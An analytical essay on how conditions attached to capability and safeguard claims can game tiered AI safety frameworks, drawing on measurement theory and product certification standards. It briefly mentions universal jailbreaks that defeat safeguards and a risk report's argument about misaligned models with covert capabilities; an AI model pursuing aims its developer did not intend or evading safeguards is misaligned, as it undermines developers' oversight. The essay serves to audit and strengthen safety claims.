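# How conditions on capability claims can game tiered AI safety frameworks, and how to state and audit such claims

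## Tiered safety frameworks and the conditions in their claims

A tiered safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sorts its models, or the safeguards around them, into ordered levels and attaches duties to each level. The levels concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Suppose a company tests a new model without tools such as a web browser or a way to run code, and the model scores below the company's "high-risk" level. The company announces that the model is "below the high-risk level when tested without tools", releases it under ordinary safeguards, and sells it with a browser and a code-running environment. The announcement is true of the version without tools, which no customer uses, but nobody knows whether the version on sale is also below the high-risk level.

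A claim's scope is the set of conditions under which it holds. In this example, the scope is the model without tools. A scope-limited claim is a claim that a system is at, above or below a level only within a stated scope. Such claims are common and mostly harmless, but they mislead when a developer acts as though they applied outside their scope.

Under most frameworks, the developer first writes down a capability threshold, the point at which a model's dangerous ability triggers further duties, and then evaluates new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must take the measures the framework specifies, which may include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), filters on what users can ask, or in some cases a halt to development. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with the nonprofit evaluator METR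 in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on mitigations by declaring a given capability unsafe until given protections were in place. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind.

### The levels at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability opens an unprecedented kind of route. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during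 development too, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Its earlier models had reached no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical, the company's first model at that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming, but the Astra decision used the existing Critical threshold. That threshold describes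 a "tool-augmented" model, and OpenAI accordingly described what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". A test without tools, like the one in the invented example, could not have shown that Astra was below the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path if nobody added mitigations. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but less than severe. Testers run early warning evaluations and set alert thresholds below the critical level, so that they are warned before a model reaches it. If a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable) and have it approved internally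 before external release. If a model reaches no level, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, so that finding is enough for release under this framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were numbered steps with lists of required controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined an ASL as a set of technical and operational measures, and committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, keeps capability thresholds but drops fixed lists of controls for future levels, which the company had found too rigid. Instead, at each threshold a developer should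 make a strong argument that a named kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely.

Anthropic also separates the mitigations it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Earlier versions combined the two. The term ASL now refers only to protections already in use. Anthropic now presents its arguments in periodic Risk Reports. Outside review of a report is compulsory when the report both covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits from its public version information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the added transparency but observed that the new reports still depend largely on the company's self-reporting.

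Comparing one chemical and biological weapons threshold from each developer shows how much a level's definition can contain. Google DeepMind's entry is its critical level. The company also sets a tracked level below it, for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

| Developer and threshold | Whom the model helps | Compared with what | What the developer plans or owes |
|---|---|---|---|
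| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training, making known threats | Tools available in 2021 | High-standard security; High-standard misuse safeguards before external release |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources, in set scenarios with severe harm | A world without generative AI | Recommended security level "2+"; safety case before external release |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | No baseline given for this threshold | Protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures |

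These definitions have conditions of their own. A model that helps a trained specialist make a known pathogen, but is of no use to a novice, stays below OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI set that condition before testing, and it is the same for every model. By contrast, a developer adds a condition such as "when tested without tools" to a claim about a particular model, possibly after seeing the results.

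### Legal weight in California and the European Union

Companies wrote the first of these frameworks as voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most compute-intensive models to write, publish and follow one. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds, which the state does not fix. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog group invoked the law in early 2026 over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding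 model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a separate compliance framework covers the statutory definition, so anyone checking Anthropic's claims under SB 53 needs the compliance framework.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Providers can show that they meet these obligations by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories write a framework with measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify the decision to go ahead and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A provider that relied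 on tests without tools would therefore have to explain how adding tools would affect its justification. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the Act's obligations.

### Ceiling claims and floor claims

A ceiling claim is a claim that a model's capability does not exceed a given level within the scope, such as "below High in cybersecurity". A floor claim is a claim that safeguards reach a given level within the scope, such as "our security meets the High standard". Developers benefit from low capability results when making a ceiling claim, because weaker models bring fewer duties, and from high safeguard results when making a floor claim, because strong safeguards fulfill the duties they have.

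A weak test helps the developer whether it measures a model's capabilities or its safeguards. Testers see less capability if they make little effort to bring out what the model can do, and fewer failures if they make little effort to break its safeguards. Anyone reading a favourable result of either kind therefore needs to find out how hard the testers tried to get an unfavourable one.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a ceiling claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in its policy. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Later that year, the company came closer still to a revised threshold, which is met, among other ways, if AI-driven automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Doubling means making two years'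 progress in one, so if the baseline is a ninefold gain a year, the doubled rate is a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic's August 2026 report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, relays METR's calculation that the figures in the private version of the report imply a factor of 1.97, and adds that most of the relevant researchers on both sides still leaned towards "not crossed". When a model is this close to a threshold, a ceiling claim depends heavily on judgment, and a small change in what counts can reverse the conclusion.

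Narrowing a floor claim usually means excluding some attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is a level of protection against theft of model weights. In May 2025, the company removed sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the standard's scope. It had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat it had in mind involved many users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards across the board) than through theft. Even if that argument is right, the change made the claim "meets ASL-3 security" easier to satisfy while the standard's name stayed the same.

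Floor and ceiling claims are easy to confuse, and one common confusion favors the developer. A company might run its dangerous-capability tests on the finished product, which refuses dangerous requests. The score would be low because of the refusals, and a user who got round them would find the capability intact. The company would be presenting evidence for a floor claim as evidence for a ceiling claim. OpenAI guards against this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest capability settings and with the best supporting software available.

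Safety frameworks that replace levels with arguments still contain both ceiling and floor claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is effectively a ceiling claim. The fifth, that harm from certain kinds of misalignment would probably be mitigated, is close to a floor claim. The seventh, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is about scope, because the rest of the argument does not cover any route to harm that the company has overlooked.

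### Why claims need conditions

No test can support a claim about a model's capability level that has no conditions. Taken literally, "this model is below High" covers every tool, user and amount of computing time, including software that nobody has written yet. OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation (the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do) as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Google DeepMind likewise warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing it, except for AI research itself, where it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does.

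Testers also fall short of their own plans. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that there was little risk it had seriously underestimated its models. That may well be right, but readers could assess the judgment only because Anthropic had disclosed the gap.

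A narrow true claim is better than a broad false one because people can act on it. A buyer who reads "without tools" knows to ask for another test before connecting any, and an auditor knows where the evidence stops. Conditions can also reconcile statements that look contradictory. Zinner recounts that on 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's AI research threshold. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it considered the threshold met. The document was about one model and the filing was about the expected course of the company's research, so both could be true.

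### When a narrowed claim games the level

A developer games a level when it narrows a claim but still gets the level's benefits for uses outside the narrowed scope. A favourable ceiling claim mostly lets the developer avoid duties, such as adding safeguards, making a safety case and undergoing outside review. A floor claim usually lets it release the model. Either claim may also reassure customers and regulators.

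Applying the test means comparing two lists, one of the conditions under which the claim holds and one of the uses for which the developer relies on it. In the example at the start, the first list has a model without tools and the second has a model with a browser and a code-running environment. The company has skipped the high-risk duties for a product it never assessed, so the claim games the level. Small changes to the facts alter the answer:

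- The company sells the model without tools and prevents customers from connecting any. The two lists match, and the narrow claim is a perfectly good one.
- It sells the model with tools, but takes on all the high-risk duties for that version. The claim is still narrow, but the company gains nothing from it outside its scope.
- It has evidence that tools make no difference to the dangerous capability, and relies on that. It is now making a broader claim, and should state it openly so that others can examine the evidence.

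Floor claims can fail in the same way. For example, a company's filters might withstand determined attacks in its chat application. If the company announces that it has high-standard safeguards and then opens an API on which the filters don't run, it has used a claim about the application to justify releasing the API.

Some frameworks already have a rule against part of this. OpenAI reapplies its framework when a significant change in deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, means that an existing report no longer reasonably applies. Under that rule, a company could hardly keep relying on the old report after adding a browser to a model it had tested without one. Someone must still decide whether a change is significant, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.

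None of this requires proof of intent. The testers may have had no browser ready in time, and a product team may have added one months later without reading the report. Customers would still have the same untested product as if somebody had planned it. Auditors can compare a claim's scope with the product, but they can seldom establish intent. A reviewer who finds "gaming" too harsh a word for an oversight can use a gentler one in a letter to the developer. The remedies are the same whatever the motive: the developer can test the product as sold, restrict it to what was tested, or accept the duties. Intent matters later, when a regulator decides whether to punish the developer. At that stage, SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives an honest developer some protection.

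## Why a level with conditions is not a level on the same scale

Suppose two models are rated for the same dangerous capability on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most dangerous). Model X reaches level 2 without tools and level 4 with a browser and a code-running environment. Model Y reaches level 1 without tools and level 3 with them, so it is less dangerous in both conditions. X's developer tests only without tools and reports "level 2 when tested without tools". Y's developer tests both ways and reports "level 3". Anyone comparing the two numbers will think X is safer, but Y has the worse label only because its developer tested it more widely.

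The mistake is to compare the levels and ignore their scopes. But including the scopes does not produce a better ranking, because levels with scopes attached do not fall into a single order, for reasons that measurement theory explains.

### What an ordinal scale allows

Safety levels form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of things but not the distances between them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished four types of scale by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, so one can swap any two. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, one can make any change that keeps the numbers in order. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so one can change the unit and the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale,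 such as length, has a true zero, so one can change only the unit.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are ordinal. Critical is above High, but the framework does not specify how far above. Numbering them 1 and 2 would convey the same information as numbering them 1 and 50.

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, set out the properties an order must have for numbers to represent it. For example, the relation "at least as capable as" between AI systems must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. It must also be complete (Luce and Suppes say "connected"), meaning that of any two systems, at least one is at least as capable as the other. If the relation has both properties on a finite collection of systems, one can number the systems so that the numbers match the order. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement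 Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building a theory of AI measurement partly on this foundation. He notes that AI performance can vary dramatically with context, so the theory must allow for measurements that are conditional on context.

Once the numbers exist, some statements about them are meaningful and others are not. In the definition that Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, use, a meaningful statement keeps its truth or falsity when one replaces every scale with another acceptable version of it. For an ordinal scale, that means any relabelling that preserves the order. "A is at a higher level than B" passes this test. Statements about average levels fail it. Suppose Model A scores level 1 in one condition and level 3 in another, while Model B scores level 2 in both:

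| Labels for the three levels | A's average | B's average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 10 | 5.5 | 2 | A |
| 1, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 5 | B |

All three sets of labels keep the levels in the same order, so no test result could show that one set is right. The ranking by averages depends entirely on the choice of labels, but A has the higher maximum and B has the higher minimum under every set. Marichal and Mesiar show that maxima, minima and medians stay at the same levels after relabelling, as long as all the scores are on one shared ordinal scale.

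Stevens wrote that averages "ought not to be used" with ordinal scales "in the strictest propriety", but granted that they often lead to fruitful results and that outlawing them would probably do no good. The error depends on how unequal the steps are. A psychologist averaging hundreds of questionnaire answers can take some reassurance from this, but a safety team averaging a few levels cannot, because nobody knows how unequal the steps between safety levels are and a single step can decide whether a company must add further safeguards.

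Luce and Suppes also point out that every experiment rests on conditions that nobody writes down, such as the absence of sudden loud noises. Omitting them is harmless when they are the same for everything the experimenter compares. But the developers of Models X and Y chose different conditions for their tests.

### Why a narrower scope never gives a worse result

Each condition in a scope is one way of using the model. People who want to misuse a model will choose whichever condition suits them best, so a safety claim has to hold in the worst one. The relevant figure for a ceiling claim is therefore the highest capability level the model reaches anywhere in the scope, and for a floor claim it is the lowest level the safeguards reach there.

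Consider an invented model in four conditions. A higher capability number means more danger, and a higher safeguard number means stronger protection.

| Condition | Capability level | Safeguard level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application, no tools | 1 | 4 |
| Chat application with a browser | 2 | 3 |
| API with a code-running environment | 4 | 2 |
| API with customer fine-tuning | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the framework imposes extra duties from capability level 3 upwards and requires safeguards of at least level 3 before release. The developer can choose among several scopes:

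| Scope of the claim | Highest capability | Lowest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 4 | 1 |
| All except fine-tuning | 4 | 2 |
| Chat application, with or without a browser | 2 | 3 |
| Chat application, no tools | 1 | 4 |

With all four conditions in scope, the model triggers the extra duties and its safeguards are too weak for release. If the developer limits both claims to the chat application, the same model is below the threshold and the same safeguards are sufficient.

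Deleting entries from any list of numbers can lower its maximum but never raise it, and can raise its minimum but never lower it. In symbols, if scope C′ lies within scope C, then max(C′) ≤ max(C) and min(C′) ≥ min(C), and any change to either value favors the developer.

Narrowing a claim improves its result only when it excludes the worst condition. Excluding fine-tuning left the capability ceiling at 4, because that figure comes from the code-running environment. Excluding the chat application would have changed neither result. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the excluded conditions where the model is likely to be most capable or its safeguards weakest.

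The argument is based on each condition having a fixed level, but testers have to estimate that level. If a company drops two conditions and spends the time it saves on the other two, its testers may find a capability they would otherwise have missed. A narrow claim can then look worse than a broad one made on the same budget, and also be more reliable. This is a good reason for a narrow scope, but only if the company actually spent the saved time on the remaining conditions.

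Unfavourable findings carry over in the opposite direction, from narrower scopes to wider ones. If a model reaches level 4 with a code-running environment, then "at most level 3" is false for every scope that includes that environment. OpenAI could therefore designate Astra as Critical based on what the model can do with the right tools, without testing it in every other condition. To show that a model is below a level, however, a developer needs evidence about the whole scope.

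### When one claim implies another

A scope-limited claim pairs a level with a scope. The ceiling claim (k, C) means "at most level k in every condition in C". It implies (k′, C′) whenever k is at most k′ and C′ lies within C, because every condition in C′ is also in C, where the model is at level k or lower and therefore at k′ or lower. For example, "at most level 2 in the chat application" implies "at most level 3 in the chat application without tools". Floor claims follow the same rule with the levels reversed, so "at least level k in C" implies "at least level k′ in C′" when k is at least k′ and C′ lies within C.

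No other implications follow from logic alone, except those involving claims that could not be false, such as "at most level 5" on a five-level scale. Any further implication needs evidence about the model, such as tests showing that a browser does not increase the capability.

Many pairs of claims therefore have no order. The claim about Model X was "at most level 2 without tools", and the claim about Model Y was "at most level 3 with or without tools". To see that neither implies the other, apply both claims to one model at a time:

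- A model at level 3 in every condition satisfies the claim made about Y but not the one made about X.
- A model at level 2 without tools and level 4 with them satisfies the claim made about X but not the one made about Y.

Two claims at the same level can also be impossible to rank by strength. "At most level 2 for novices with a browser" and "at most level 2 for experts without tools" cover different conditions, so either could be true while the other is false.

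Implication between claims is transitive but not complete, because for some pairs of claims neither implies the other. A numerical scale requires both properties, so no numbering can represent this partial order exactly. One could still invent a score, for instance by adding half a point to the level for every tool that the scope excludes. The score would rank the claims about X and Y, but the ranking would depend on somebody's decision that two excluded tools are worth one level, which neither developer's test results could confirm or refute.

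The extreme case of narrowing is the empty scope, which contains no conditions. Every claim about it is true, because there is no condition in which the claim could fail. "At most level 1" holds even for the most dangerous model, and "safeguards of at least level 5" holds even for a model with no safeguards. Marichal and Mesiar give the matching convention for bounded scales, in which the maximum of an empty list is the bottom of the scale and the minimum is the top. A developer that narrowed a scope to nothing would therefore get the lowest capability level and the highest safeguard level.

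A developer can accidentally write a claim that covers no real use. Each qualification narrows the claim, so several sensible ones together may exclude everything that occurs in practice. Suppose a claim covers "verified researchers using the model offline, with the provider's monitoring switched on". If the monitoring needs an internet connection, no user can be in scope. The claim is then true, but readers learn nothing about risk from it. Developers can guard against this by naming at least one real use that meets all the qualifications at once.

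### What a single scale does to pairs that have no order

Software permissions raise a similar problem, and there both the scales and the underlying facts are public. Security guidance is to give an AI agent that uses other programs the least authority that will do the job. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined whether there is always a single least set of permissions. Using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, Xu counted one set as smaller than another only if the operations it allowed were a strict subset of the other's. On about 30 to 33% of the tasks built from Microsoft's tables, and 3.2% of those built from Google's, several sets were each sufficient and none was smaller than the others.

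Microsoft also gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. In the two main authorisation modes, 67% and 74% of the unordered pairs have the same level. Two permissions that would each let an agent list and create certain access grants are both at level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other 11. Someone who sees only the level would have no reason to prefer either.

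Those percentages overstate what the missing order contributes, because most of the ties arise from the coarseness of a four-level scale. About 61% of the ordered pairs were also rated equal on the same scale, even though one set in each pair was smaller. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the difference almost disappeared in one mode and was about three percentage points in the other.

A finer scale would break the ties, but Xu found that the resulting order often depends on what one measures. He scored each set of permissions by the number of operations it allowed, how many of them changed data or settings, how many services it reached, and whether it reached administrative functions. Depending on the set of tables, two of these measures ranked 16% to 29% of the unordered pairs in opposite ways. For example, one permission sufficient for reading information about a project in BigQuery,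 Google's data-analysis service, allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Another sufficient permission allows 565 operations, but only 61 of them change something. Which permission counts as smaller depends on whether the owner is more worried about exposure or alteration.

Xu recommends reporting all four measures instead of a single level, and showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. Without the alternatives, the approver may not see that a choice with good scores was a poor one. Six leading AI models, choosing from mixed lists, picked a set with no smaller sufficient alternative 99% of the time, but in 22% of cases another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one.

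Xu generated his tasks from the companies' tables, so the rates do not describe what working agents encounter. Permissions also differ from safety claims, but a permission covers a set of operations much as a claim covers a set of conditions. In both cases, a single number has to rank or tie pairs that have no inherent order.

### Whether a finer scale would solve the problem

The most developed attempt at a more precise measure than safety levels is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on each. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. They designed these as ratio scales, on which level 6 is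 meant to be twice as demanding as level 3. The ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these are ordinal in form, but argue that the steps are comparable because each corresponds to roughly a tenfold fall in the share of people who could answer correctly.

If that argument holds, their method solves two problems. First, averages become meaningful, because the only permitted way to rescale the scores is to multiply them all by the same number. If Model A scores 1 and 3 and Model B scores 2 and 2, their averages tie in any unit. Second, the results no longer depend on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower that figure below 40% but leave the model's ability score at 4.3.

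The problem of scope remains on a ratio scale, because the argument about maxima and minima used only the order of the numbers, and ratio scales have an order too. If a model's ability is 2.7 without tools and 4.3 with them, a developer can gain just as much by reporting 2.7 as by reporting "level 2". Using averages does not prevent this either, since dropping the worst condition improves an average whenever the other conditions are better.

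The study's scores also depend on conditions. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 at its "low" reasoning effort setting. They limited most models to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, and o1 and the other reasoning models to 16,384. These choices are reasonable for research, but they mean that o1's ability scores describe o1 at low effort. The 50% convention also matters, because an attacker may be satisfied with a much lower success rate. If a model succeeds at a harder task one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes twenty attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success.

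Using eighteen scales also makes the ordering partial again. A model that scores 4 in logic and 2 in science ranks neither above nor below one that scores 2 in logic and 4 in science.

Better scales could help with prediction. Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to predict whether a model would answer new questions correctly, and did so better than the alternatives they tried, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. If someone could predict equally well how a model's ability changes with new tools or more computing time, a developer could test a few conditions and use the results to justify a claim about many. But the study ran each model in a single set-up, so it provides no evidence that such predictions would work.

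### Three ways back to a single level

Frameworks need a single level for each system because a duty either applies or does not. One way to assign that level is to grade the system within whatever scope its developer declares. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) does this with a nine-level scale of how ready an AI technology is for use. A panel of language models reads a project description and assigns a level. If the description claims more than its evidence covers, the panel grades the broad claim, usually at a lower level. If the description restricts its scope, the panel grades it within that restriction.

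This rule penalizes overclaiming, and it suits an investor who wants to know whether a narrow product works. If safety levels used it, two descriptions of one system could earn different levels, with the narrower description getting the better one, even though an attacker has no reason to stay within the description. RAIL has a related weakness in how it treats gaps. Known deficiencies, such as doubts about whether the data is used legally, cap the level, and the final level is the lowest of these caps and the level that the other evidence supports. Leaving out a legal problem removes a cap, just as narrowing the scope does, so the omission can raise the level but never lower it. Vasquez and colleagues chose to treat silence as neutral because their classifier has only the text to work from, but a safety reviewer can ask questions and should treat silence as a reason to ask them.

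Another approach adds a second axis for breadth. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes how Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* classifies progress towards artificial general intelligence by separating how well a system performs from how general it is. He also observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort are allowed. A second axis makes some of these choices visible, much as driving automation levels come with a stated domain of operation. Readers can then see that "level 2, narrow" and "level 3, broad" are different kinds of result.

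The two-part label is less misleading than a single number, but some combinations still cannot be ranked against each other, so the framework must specify which duties go with each combination. Breadth is also hard to put on one axis. A scope with a browser but no code-running environment is neither broader nor narrower than one with the environment but no browser. If only one of them matches the product on sale, labelling both "medium" would hide a difference that matters.

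The remaining approach is for someone other than the claimant to set the scope by fixing a list of reference conditions before testing. Every claim at a level must be assessed under all of these conditions. The reported level is the worst result, meaning the maximum for capabilities and the minimum for safeguards. Every claim then has the same scope, so only the levels differ and the order is complete again. If the list for Models X and Y consisted of "no tools" and "browser and code-running environment", X would be at level 4 and Y at level 3, which ranks them correctly. OpenAI's Critical threshold already contains one reference condition, since it describes a tool-augmented model.

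Taking the worst result is valid only when the levels mean the same thing in every condition. Separate hazards usually have separate scales. Suppose Model P is at level 2 in cybersecurity and level 1 in biology, and Model Q is the reverse. Relabelling cybersecurity's level 2 as 5 gives P the higher maximum, while relabelling biology's level 2 as 5 instead gives Q the higher maximum. Marichal and Mesiar report that when the scales are independent, a rule built from maxima and minima gives the same ranking after any such relabelling only if it uses one scale and ignores the others. Each hazard therefore needs its own level. A shared list of conditions would likewise not make OpenAI's levels comparable with Google DeepMind's, because the companies define their levels differently.

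Reference conditions also require some judgment. Someone must choose the list, and the worst result on it gives no assurance about a tool that appears the following month. Its maintainers will have to update it, and levels from the old list are not comparable with levels from the new list until someone retests the older model under the new one. Every level should therefore carry the date or version of its list.

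A common list can also be unfair to a restricted product. If a company sells a model only in a chat application and reliably prevents customers from connecting tools, a level based on a code-running environment overstates the product's danger. The company could publish a scope-limited claim beside the reference level, and the framework could use that claim for duties that concern only the product. The reference level should still determine how the model's weights are protected, because a thief who copies them can connect any tool.

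## How product certification handles the scope of a claim

Every product certificate has limits. A security certificate for an operating system, for example, covers particular versions on particular machines. Certifiers have therefore had to decide who may set these limits, where to write them down, and what happens when a customer uses the product outside them. Computer security and automated driving both have numbered levels with conditions attached, and in both fields the numbers became better known than the conditions.

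### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 17000

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the vocabulary that certifiers share. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard in September 2025. Its main terms fit the earlier example of a company that tested a model without tools and sold it with a browser and a code-running environment:

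| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Whatever the requirements apply to, such as a product, a process or a claim | The model without tools |
| Specified requirement | A stated need or expectation | Capability below the high-risk level |
| Attestation | Issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that the object fulfils the requirements | The company's announcement |
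| Scope of attestation | The range or characteristics of the objects that the statement covers | Models without tools |

ISO/IEC's "scope of attestation" specifies only which objects a statement covers. The requirement can also contain a condition, even when the scope of attestation lists every version of the model. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology is restricted to novices. An auditor therefore has to read the definition of the object and the wording of the requirement as well as the line headed "scope".

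The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first party provides the object being assessed or is that object. A second party has a user's interest in the object, and ISO/IEC includes both buyers and regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A first-party attestation is called a declaration, and a third-party attestation is called a certification. An AI developer that announces its own model is below a threshold is therefore making a declaration, however thorough the tests were.

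An outside firm's work still counts as first-party if the firm acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. Payment alone does not make the work first-party, since developers usually pay for certification too. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so a reader needs to know who chose the tests and who could stop the firm from publishing the results.

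The body that issued a statement of conformity can also later suspend it for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it. For example, an evaluator that had certified a model for chat and API use could suspend the certification for API use when a new tool was added to the API, and keep it in force for chat.

### What a declaration must contain, and how others check it

ISO/IEC 17050-1, published in 2004, sets the contents of a supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier must give:

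- a unique identification of the declaration;
- the issuer's name and contact address;
- the object, identified by details such as its name, type or model number;
- the statement of conformity itself;
- a complete and clear list of the requirements, including any options the supplier selected;
- the date and place of issue;
- the signature, name and function of whoever signs for the issuer;
- any limitation on the declaration's validity.

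To meet this standard, a company announcing that its model is "below the high-risk level when tested without tools" would have to identify the version of the model and of the framework, and name a person who answers for the claim. It would also have to list the sale of the model with tools as a limitation, or stop relying on the declaration for that product. The supplier must re-evaluate the declaration after a significant change to the object's design or to the requirements. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17050-2, covers the supporting documents.

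ISO/IEC 17029, published in 2019, covers organisations that check other people's claims. It treats a claim as information that the client declares, and the organisation assesses that claim through verification or validation, which ISO/IEC also defines in its general vocabulary. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about a specific intended future use is plausible. The claim "The model scored below the threshold in July, without tools" therefore needs verification. The claim "The model will stay below the threshold when customers connect their own tools" needs validation, and the July test results are not enough on their own to validate it.

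Before the work starts, the client and the checking body agree on the requirements, the scope and, where the scheme calls for it, the level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the work should provide. This agreement makes the claim much easier to test, but it does little about a claim that is too narrow, because the client drafts the claim and the checking body confirms it as drafted. The checking body could truthfully confirm the July result without mentioning that the product on sale has a browser. To prevent that, whoever runs the scheme has to specify what every claim must cover.

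### Levels, targets and profiles in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The target of evaluation is the product in the version and configuration that the evaluators examine. A document called the security target lists the security functions the product should have and the conditions under which they should work. A vendor can base its security target on a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, such as an operating system or a firewall.

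The level comes from a different part of the standard. Evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, run from 1 to 7 and grade how rigorously the evaluators checked the product. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), a trade magazine's guide for system administrators, described them roughly as follows:

| Level | Short description | Some of what it involves |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The functions work correctly |
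| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The tester receives design information |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | A search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | An independent search for vulnerabilities; sound commercial development practices |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Specialised security engineering |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified, designed and tested | A systematic search for covert channels, which are hidden routes for leaking information |
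| EAL7 | Formally verified, designed and tested | Mathematical verification of key parts |

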